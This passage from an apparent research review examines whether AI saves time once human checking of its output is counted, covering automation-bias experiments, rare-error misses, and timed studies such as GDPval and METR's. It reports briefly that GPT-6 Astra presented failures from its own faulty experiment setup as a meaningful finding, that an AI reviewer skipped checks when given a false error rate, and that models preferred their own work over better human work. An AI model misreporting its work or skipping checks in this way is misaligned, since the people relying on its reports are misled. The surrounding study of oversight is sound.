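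The model also assumes that the reviewer reads the whole draft for the planned time. If the reviewer stops at the first error instead, 0.60% of briefs go out with an error when the AI's error rate is 30%, and 0.84% when it is 2%, so slightly more errors get through with the better AI system. Lijo also assumes that a draft has at most one important error, that repairs always work and that reviewers raise no false alarms.

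For human reviewers, the weakest assumption may be that κ stays the same as errors become rarer. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images of blood. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51% of these cells on average, and majority votes among seven students missed even more. Individual students missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

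Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 positive and 50 negative cases to a hospital's regular breast screening over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of these cancers than when they read the same cases in a session where half were positive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the problem as stubborn and difficult to mitigate.

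*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues on this basis that checking very accurate AI output can cost more than checking worse output. Lijo's formula shows how that could happen. If a fall in the error rate from 10% to 2% doubled κ from 5 minutes to 10, the share of briefs sent with an error would double to 1.7%. The evidence doesn't show that κ would behave like this. Epping and colleagues also found fewer false alarms when cancerous cells were rare, so part of the effect was that the students had become less willing to flag anything. An analyst who looks up every figure may be less affected than one who scans the page for something odd.

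### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested the model on an AI reviewer, because an experimenter can control both the true error rate and the rate stated in the reviewer's instructions. Each draft gave revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies, nine figures in all. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter. The companies filed their accounts after the AI models' training data were collected, so the reviewer couldn't rely on memory.

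The reviewer was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. It could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and was better than no check if the error rate was above 4.5%. Lijo fixed the hypotheses and analysis before the main run of 540 sessions.

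When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as the model predicts. But it almost never checked only some of the lines, making either no lookups or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it made no lookups in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and at 10% and above it always did.

Partial checks would have been useful. In a separate trial that limited the number of lookups, one lookup caught 32% of planted errors, three caught 48% and nine caught all of them. At a 5% error rate, a single lookup would have saved about 4 minutes per draft compared with checking nothing or checking everything, after accounting for escaped errors. At error rates of 10% or more, the reviewer always checked everything and let no errors through. Lijo's formula predicts a small constant escape rate at those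 error rates because it assumes an unlimited number of places to look.

To test over-trust, Lijo gave the reviewer 40 drafts and said that 3% contained an error, when 30% did. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the drafts, and a wrong figure survived in 22.5% of the final briefs (95% interval 10% to 35%). When the instructions gave the true rate, the reviewer made at least one lookup on every draft and no errors escaped. Using the time values in the instructions, over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to escaped errors.

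Whenever the reviewer looked up a line that exposed an error, it corrected the error, so errors got through only where it hadn't looked. Skipping the check would have been reasonable if the error rate had really been 3%, which is below the 4.5% break-even point. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews, it described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of briefs still went out with errors.

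This is good evidence that a false error rate can make one AI model stop checking when its instructions include explicit costs. It isn't direct evidence about people, who are rarely told what each lookup costs and may keep checking from habit or professional pride. Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Lijo planned to compare the two, but the smaller model that wrote the unaltered drafts, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors in 140 briefs.

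Reviewing Haiku's drafts was a waste. Sonnet, given no information about Haiku's record, checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. Drafting with Haiku and reviewing with Sonnet cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the brief alone, and took 3.2 times as long. If the 140 error-free briefs were independent, Haiku's error rate would be below 2.1% with 95% confidence, well below the break-even point. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company accounts, so the true upper bound is higher.

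## Experiments on people who check AI output

In Lijo's test, the AI reviewer corrected every wrong figure it looked up. People are less dependable, and can accept a wrong figure even when the right one is on the screen. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving people AI output that contains known errors and counting how many they catch.

### Checking figures from emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 people recruited online a task much like checking the wage rates in the care-home brief. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure for one year and one category of emissions, supposedly extracted by an AI, and the participant marked the figure correct or incorrect. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, basing the errors on ones that language models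 had made with similar tables.

The experiment randomly varied three things. The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong. Some participants only had to flag wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. Half could win a £0.75 bonus, on top of the £1.95 task payment, by finishing among the most accurate tenth. Everyone then checked the same seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure, and only these seven counted.

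The bonus made no clear difference, perhaps because it was small and few people could win it. Participants whose first three figures were all wrong were no more alert afterwards than those whose first three were all correct. The paper mentions no feedback between tables, so people who missed the early errors may not have known there were any.

Requiring people to supply the correct figure made them flag less often. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for those who only had to flag. The extra work seems to have made people more reluctant to flag, but no worse at telling correct figures from incorrect ones. That reluctance would still be a problem for the care-home brief, where a missed error wastes hours and a false alarm wastes a few minutes.

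Neither score is impressive, since someone who rejected all seven figures would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of misprints and about 77% of figures copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the task's rules about what counts, although those rules appeared on every screen. On another table the AI's figure was right, but confirming it required knowing how companies account for purchased electricity, and only 21% of participants answered correctly. Excessive trust in the AI can't explain that result, because trusting it would have given the right answer.

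Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographic factors did. A week before the test, 1,230 of the participants had answered questions about AI. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. This is only a correlation, and the test favoured suspicious people because most of the figures that counted were wrong. Suppose suspicion makes a reviewer flag an extra 5% of the wrong figures and an extra 5% of the right ones. That would raise accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in this test, but lower it by 4.5 points if only one figure in twenty were wrong. A sceptical attitude alone is therefore a doubtful reason to hire a reviewer.

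### Why an unaided group matters

Beck and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no group working without AI suggestions. Participants accepted about 23% of the figures that came from the wrong year or category, but people who look up a figure themselves also sometimes read the wrong row. The AI's suggestion explains little of the 23% if they do so 20% of the time, but most of it if they do so 5% of the time. A count of accepted errors can't distinguish automation bias from haste, tiredness or misunderstanding the table.

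Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, proposes an experiment that could separate them. It would randomly assign skilled researchers to extract data from published studies with AI as an assistant, a second coder or a judge, or without AI. If AI causes bias, the groups that use it should make more errors than the group that doesn't.

*Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports experiments in which 977 participants, including students and professionals, decided which research abstracts belonged in a literature review. Some saw an AI recommendation to include the abstract, some saw AI advice to exclude it, and a comparison group saw no AI verdict. The AI verdicts strongly and consistently biased people's decisions. Ordinary inattention wouldn't explain the differences between the groups, since it could affect all of them equally. A prestigious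 journal's name had much less influence.

Comparing people who see an AI's answer with people who work unaided measures the whole effect of seeing that answer, but the same answer from a colleague might have had the same effect. To test whether the source matters, researchers have to keep the answer fixed and change only who supposedly gave it.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, ran an experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a mark of 5 out of 10. Some teachers read that a colleague had given the mark, and others read that an algorithm had.

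For about half the teachers, four of the answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off.

The label mattered only when the mark was too harsh. Teachers' marks were then off by an average of 1.38 points when the 5 was labelled as a colleague's and 1.58 points when it was labelled as an AI's. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the average error with the colleague label. When the mark was too lenient, the average error was 1.93 points with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

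The range of plausible effects for lenient marks is wide enough to include one as large as the effect for harsh marks, but when Goulas and colleagues analysed both kinds of mark together, the effects differed significantly. Lenient marks also left the larger gap whoever had given them, so the biggest errors in this experiment had little to do with AI.

Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people assume a strict AI is competent. In the statistical analysis, the teachers' ratings of the grader's ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks. But the teachers gave those ratings after marking, and may have been justifying what they had just done. The paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader as more able in both scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

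The label's effect was larger among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, though some of these differences are uncertain. The task was unusually easy to check, since a teacher could work out the fair mark by counting the right answers. Teachers are therefore unlikely to have left a harsh mark too low because they didn't know the fair one. But the experiment can't show how teachers would treat an AI's mark for an essay, where the fair mark is open to dispute.

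### Doctors with faulty advice

Researchers usually plant more serious errors in medical trials. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which were error-free for half the physicians and contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases for the other half. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted them.

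Physicians who received error-free AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference across all six cases was 14 points. If it came entirely from the three cases with flawed advice, scores on those cases fell by about 28 points.

The trial had no unaided group, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. If these physicians would have scored 73% without AI, the planted errors only cancelled out the benefit of the good advice, but if they would have scored 80%, the flawed advice left them worse off than no advice. The trial does show that physicians can still be misled by AI errors after a course in AI literacy.

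Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
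|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they again lack an unaided baseline. But the wrong suggestions probably did harm, because otherwise very experienced radiologists would have to misjudge more than half of these mammograms unaided. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that did include a baseline. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, and incorrect advice pushed their accuracy significantly below the baseline.

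Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* examined whether physicians who worked with a chatbot's assessments wrote different clinical notes from those who didn't. A classifier could tell the notes apart only slightly better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about how physicians handle errors, because nobody planted any, and a physician who followed good advice might write much the same notes as one who reached that view alone.

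### Noticing an error and acting on it

Dong, Lin and Lee (2026), in *EduPanel*, studied separately whether reviewers notice that something is wrong and whether they act on it. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first scored each video alone, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed with each, and could change their own scores.

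Dong and colleagues altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale, and judged 26 of these planted errors clear enough to analyse. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention the alterations.

On average, the experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's sound scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were off by four points, but only 29% of those off by two. They spotted excessive praise more often (51%) than excessive criticism (40%), which fits the Greek teachers' greater deference to a harsh AI mark. With only 26 errors, that may be a coincidence.

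About one score in four was wrong in this analysis. If only 50 in every 1,000 were wrong, and the experts flagged wrong and correct scores at the same rates as before, they would flag 22 of the errors along with 95 correct scores. They would have to investigate more than five flags for each error they found, and would still miss 28 errors.

The experts revised their own score in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a sound AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a problem without changing their rating. That may have been sensible, because they had already scored the video themselves, and an expert who thought the AI was wrong had good reason to keep that score. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a workflow where the AI's output stands unless somebody changes it. If an analyst doubts a figure but sends the brief anyway, any error in the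 figure remains.

The AI also helped. On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's comments. The improvement was only 0.05 to 0.10 points when Dong and colleagues used reference scores based on the human ratings alone. Nobody scored the videos twice without AI, so some of the improvement may come from taking a second look. In one case, though, the AI flagged an error that all 12 experts had missed, in a video on cell division that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage.

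### How AI helped radiologists find more cancers

The largest trial of people working with AI had a much better result than the experiments with planted errors. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on a trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to screening with or without AI. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the higher detection rate didn't come with a higher rate of false alarms.

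Cancers found between screenings were also slightly less common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that the AI-supported method was no worse.

In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe a procedure in which radiologists read mammograms with AI support rather than approving a finished draft. Usually, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the new procedure, the AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists first read the images without the marks. Among the first 80,000 women, the new procedure needed 44% fewer readings.

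So the AI mainly determined where a second reader should look, and a radiologist still searched every mammogram. The charity could similarly have an AI system rank the eleven homes by how likely their cost estimates are to be wrong. The analyst would check every estimate, and a colleague would recheck the riskiest ones.

The readings weren't fully independent of the AI, because radiologists knew the risk score from the start. They were also told to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false. The trial compared whole procedures, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second readings. It also doesn't contradict the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, because radiologists may follow bad suggestions and still do better overall with a system that is usually right.

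### Anchoring, reduced search and deference

People might accept a wrong answer because of anchoring, the tendency to adjust too little from the first number they see. The Greek teachers' average mark fits this explanation, since it fell between the suggested 5 and the fair mark. But it would also fall there if half the teachers corrected the mark fully and half left it alone. The experiment had no comparison group of teachers who marked without a suggestion, so it can't show how much the 5 influenced the marks.

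Another possibility is that reviewers look at less of the evidence once they have an answer. The participants in the emissions experiment spent 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each later one, but they may have become quicker with practice. They spent almost the same time on wrong figures as on correct ones. After adjustment for other factors, those who took longer overall caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. None of these measurements shows where people looked. Lijo could see every lookup the AI reviewer made, and experiments on people would be more informative if researchers kept similar records.

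Deference means giving way to the AI even when contrary evidence is in view. The Greek experiment is the cleanest test, because the list of right answers was on the page and only the label changed. Participants deferred to harsh AI marks, but the effect was small, at 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. The radiologists' results suggest deference can be much stronger when the right answer is harder to establish. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer more as AI output becomes harder to verify.

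These explanations don't account for the many participants who couldn't apply the emissions rules. More suspicion or more time would do little to help someone who doesn't know what the figure should include. Reviewers at Microsoft had the same difficulty with unfamiliar code.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe and colleagues (2005) first measured the tendency to miss rare targets by asking people to search images. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a breast-screening experiment by Evans and colleagues in which the miss rate was 12% when half the cases were positive and 30% during normal screening.

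When errors are rare, fewer escape in total, even though people miss a larger share of them. At Wolfe's miss rates, people checking 1,000 items would miss 35 errors at a 50% error rate and 3 at a 1% error rate. If they still missed only 7% of errors at the lower rate, they would miss 0.7. As AI improves, its users may therefore see fewer errors while human review removes a smaller share of those that remain.

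Whether reviewers catch an error may depend on how common that kind of error is, as well as on the overall error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the kinds that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An analyst who often corrects wage rates might keep looking for those errors and overlook a rarer one, such as a home that the AI has counted twice.

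It is risky to apply the hit rates from planted-error experiments to everyday work, where errors may be much rarer. Errors affected 57% of the emissions figures that counted, half the cases seen by physicians who received flawed advice, and 30% of the later suggestions shown to radiologists. Someone who checks a good AI system may see one error in a hundred drafts. Checking the emissions tables also took only about nine minutes in total, which is too short to show fatigue or a decline in care over months. None of these experiments measured how hit rates change as errors in AI drafts become rarer, so the effect on people reading reports or code remains a guess based on visual search.

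The Swedish procedure partly avoids the problem by concentrating the cancers in the examinations that two readers check. Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies in which the highest risk score, given to about a tenth of examinations, covered 87–90% of the cancers found at screening. If the same held in the trial, screening found a cancer in around one in 20 of the examinations with two readers, compared with about one in 160 overall. The rate among the rest would be below one in 1,000, so the remaining cancers may have become harder to notice.

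Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argue that letting people correct their responses easily reduces the misses, which suggests that many are hasty answers. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of them to drifting attention. Their study had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. Letting reviewers undo an approval would help with hasty answers, but not if their minds were wandering both when they approved the work and when they could have undone the approval.

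### Changes to the way people review

Explanations, the most obvious remedy for automation bias, have a poor record. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they don't consistently reduce the bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Macnamara warns that detailed explanations can lead people to rely on a system too much, while sparser ones can make them question it. This isn't surprising if the same system writes both the answer and the explanation, since it can give a persuasive reason for a wrong answer.

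A warning from other AI systems worked better in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In this trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

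The trial tested both additions together, so either could have been responsible. The traffic light may also have worked by showing physicians which advice was wrong, without making them more careful. The errors may have been easy to flag because researchers planted them, and the other models were not particularly likely to share them. AI systems can share the errors they make on their own, as with the nine AI judges that were all wrong on the same 51 items.

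Paying for accuracy had no effect in the emissions experiment, but the way a reward is divided may matter more than its size. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets helped people find the rare ones, although a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. A bonus for overall accuracy becomes a weaker incentive as errors become rarer. Paying for each error found would reward the search directly, but it could also encourage false alarms.

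Reviewers can also judge the work before they see the AI's answer. The Swedish radiologists and the experts with the teaching videos did this in part. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using an AI chatbot, and their accuracy rose. None of these studies randomly assigned some people to judge first and others to see the AI's answer straight away, so they can't establish that the order made the difference. But Dong and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which interfaces designed to make people think first reduced over-reliance on AI.

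Judging first takes time, and an analyst who costed all eleven homes before opening the AI's brief would lose most of the benefit of having it. It would be quicker to write down only a rough total and the main factors that should affect it. The analyst could then compare these with the brief, and might notice that night-shift agency staff were missing.

Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether each figure is right and another correct the flagged ones, so that flagging an error doesn't create work for the person who flags it. They haven't tested this, and it would require two people to understand each faulty draft.

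The best-supported way to help reviewers catch rare errors is to plant some, which makes errors less rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one, mixing in short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets, and it also increased false alarms.

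More recently, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that adding known targets, with feedback, to a search task also reduced misses. The benefit depended on how often the planted targets matched the ones people later had to find. Planting wrong wage rates in the charity's briefs would therefore mostly help the analyst catch wrong wage rates, and would help much less with a missing cost if nobody had planted that kind of error.

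## Timed studies of work done with AI and then reviewed

Deciding whether AI helped requires measuring both how long the work took and how many errors it contained. Researchers who time people working with AI often don't count the errors, and those who plant errors usually count mistakes but pay little attention to time.

### Putting a price on the errors

Lijo defines time saved as the share of the usual working time that AI removes, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average time with AI to the average time without it. Excess escaped defects are the share of finished pieces that contain an error when people use AI, minus the share when they don't. To measure this, an auditor has to check work done with and without AI, not knowing which pieces involved AI.

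The care-home brief took three hours by hand and averaged 72 minutes with AI after repairs, so the time saved is 60%. Suppose an audit then finds an error in 4% of the briefs written by hand and 7% of those written with AI. AI saves 108 minutes a brief and lets through three extra errors per hundred. The break-even defect cost is the first number divided by the second:

108 / 0.03 = 3,600 minutes

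AI is worth using only if an error that escapes review takes less than 60 hours to sort out. Lijo borrowed the idea from health economists, who compare treatments by the cost of each extra unit of health.

The rule reverses when AI makes the work slower but more accurate: AI is then worth using only if errors cost more than the break-even figure. Lijo cites a trial by Goh and colleagues in which physicians with AI took about two minutes longer per case but scored higher for reasoning. When AI improves both speed and accuracy, there is no need to put a price on errors.

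Lijo's definition counts the time of the worker who hands over the brief. If a colleague also reviews it, the total has to include the colleague's time, or the saving will look larger than it is.

### Where the time goes in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of review time. The paper introduces a benchmark of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared AI drafts with a professional's work without being told which was which.

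A professional needed 404 minutes on average to do one of these 220 tasks, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess the results. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced a draft in about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of its comparisons. If a professional reviews every draft and redoes the ones that don't win, the average task takes

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

That makes the work 1.12 times as fast. The saving is almost 400 minutes if only drafting is counted, but review takes 109 minutes and redoing failed drafts takes another 246, which leaves a saving of 44 minutes.

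| What happens to GPT-5's drafts | Average minutes per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews them | 4.5 | 90 |
| Reviewer accepts 39% and redoes the rest | 360 | 1.12 |
| Reviewer accepts 80% and redoes the rest | 194 | 2.1 |
| Reviewer accepts all of them | 113.5 | 3.6 |

The last row shows the general speedup ceiling applied to these tasks. As long as review takes 109 minutes, a better model can exceed that ceiling by a fraction at most.

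The 80% row may be closer to ordinary practice than the 39% row, because a draft can be usable without beating an expert's. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to grade drafts that had lost, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If those ratings are typical of all the drafts that didn't win, about 82% of GPT-5's drafts were usable. But many of the usable drafts that didn't win were worse than what the professional would have written, so part of the extra speed comes from accepting a lower standard.

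Reviewing drafts takes more time than it saves if fewer than about 28% of them are acceptable. GPT-4o, an older model, won 12.5% of its comparisons, so it would have made the professionals slower.

Patwardhan and colleagues also consider asking for a new draft each time one fails, which raises GPT-5's speedup to 1.39. Their calculation assumes that every new draft has the same 39% chance of success. If half the tasks had a 68% chance and half a 10% chance, the average would still be 39%, but retrying until a draft succeeded would take 651 minutes. A sensible professional would give up on the hard tasks sooner. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the professional could also save time by improving the request after each failure and reviewing later drafts faster.

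Several inputs to the calculation are rough. The professionals estimated their own working times, although other experts checked the estimates. The 109 minutes is the time experts spent grading, which included comparing rival pieces of work, so reviewing a single draft might be quicker. The calculation also leaves out the time spent writing the request. The benchmark's requests were detailed, and GPT-5 did worse in a test with requests less than half as long. Including half an hour to write each request would cut the 1.12 to 1.04.

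Leaving out review of the professional's own work understates the speedup. If a supervisor would also have spent 109 minutes reviewing that work, the speedup rises from 1.12 to 1.20.

### Acceptance rates for newer models

More recent acceptance rates come from the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. When the benchmark came out, the best AI agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

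These rates show how much the result depends on the model. If drafting and review together took 28% of the usual time, as they did for GPT-5, and every failed project had to be redone, using Fable 5 would take longer than working without AI, while using Fable 5.2 would be about 15% faster. This is only an illustration, because the rates don't belong in the GDPval formula. They come from different projects, which may take much more or less time to review.

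### Developers who were slower with AI

GDPval's speedups are calculations, since nobody timed professionals using the drafts. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) timed 16 developers on 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI.

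Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The 19% figure is the typical proportional change. Lijo reanalysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, because times varied more with AI and a few very long tasks weigh heavily in a total. Both figures are uncertain because there were only 16 developers. The published 95% interval for the 19% figure was 2% to 39%, and a method better suited to small groups gave an interval that just included zero. Since each developer did each task only once, the data are not enough to determine how often AI helped. Lijo calculates that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%.

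The trial is now mostly of historical interest because the developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through a code editor, before coding agents that work for long stretches became common.

### The tasks developers wouldn't do by hand

METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). It considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger.

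The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without.

Leaving out a single task of that kind can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves no time, and one 20-hour task that it cuts to two hours. AI reduces the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

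METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made them less willing to accept tasks they disliked. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, finds an overall speedup of about 6%, with speedups from 5% to 25% for different tasks and developers. Adjusting for the mix of tasks and developers gives 20%, but the analysis deliberately used high-end values to see how much selection could matter.

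Task times became harder to measure because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran, and some found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. Some also said that the quality of the finished code, or the number of tests that came with it, differed depending on whether they had used AI, in which case the times being compared are for different products.

### Consultants who were faster and more often wrong

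Calculating a break-even defect cost requires data on errors as well as time. Among the main published studies that Lijo reviewed, only one of those showing a trade-off between speed and accuracy reported quality as an error rate. In that study, Dell'Acqua and colleagues deliberately chose an ordinary-looking task that GPT-4, a 2023 model, handled badly, and gave it to management consultants.

| Consultants | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even defect cost |
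|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | |
| With GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

AI was worth using on this task only if a wrong answer took less than about 48 minutes to correct. If somebody noticed the mistake at once, a consultant could redo the whole task in 38 minutes, so AI would still be worth using, though only just. If a client had already acted on the answer, AI would almost certainly not be worth using. The consultants who had learned about prompting were the fastest and the least accurate, so they evidently hadn't learned when to doubt AI's answers.

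The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much. But even people who knew its error rate might have checked very little, because a wrong answer in an experiment has almost no consequences for them. Lijo suggests separating these explanations by varying the stakes or telling participants how often the model is wrong.

The 48-minute figure applies to a task designed to lead GPT-4 into error, and most consulting work isn't like that. On tasks that GPT-4 handled well, consultants finished in 25% less time and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality. Suppose one task in ten was of the error-prone kind, and on the other nine AI saved a quarter of the time and added no errors. If every task took 38 minutes by hand, the break-even figure for consultants with the prompting overview would rise to about 390 minutes. A firm would need to know how common the error-prone tasks are before it could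 use either figure, and they are hard to count because they look like other tasks.

### What current models still leave to the reviewer

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested much newer models on its own work. In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that on every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65% when their work was graded by hand.

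An earlier round shows the errors more clearly. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and planning research. Each model had about as much background as a new employee would get, its own Google account and one attempt, with no human help. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that Epoch would have rejected the work on every task or sent it back for revision.

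In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. To catch this mistake, a reviewer would have to ask why the runs had failed, because the percentage itself matched the data.

The time AI saves depends on how long it takes to find and repair the faults in its draft, so a score of 82% doesn't mean that AI saves 82% of the work. Epoch's graders had a list of requirements, whereas the charity's analyst would have to find the missing 18% without one. The hardest requirements may also be the ones the model missed. But a draft that needs revision can still be useful, as first drafts by people often are.

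Hong found in November that the models also preferred their own output to better human work. An analyst who asked a model to choose between its own brief and a colleague's could therefore end up with the worse one.

When a model meets the standard, it can start saving time quickly. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

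### Errors that surface after the clock stops

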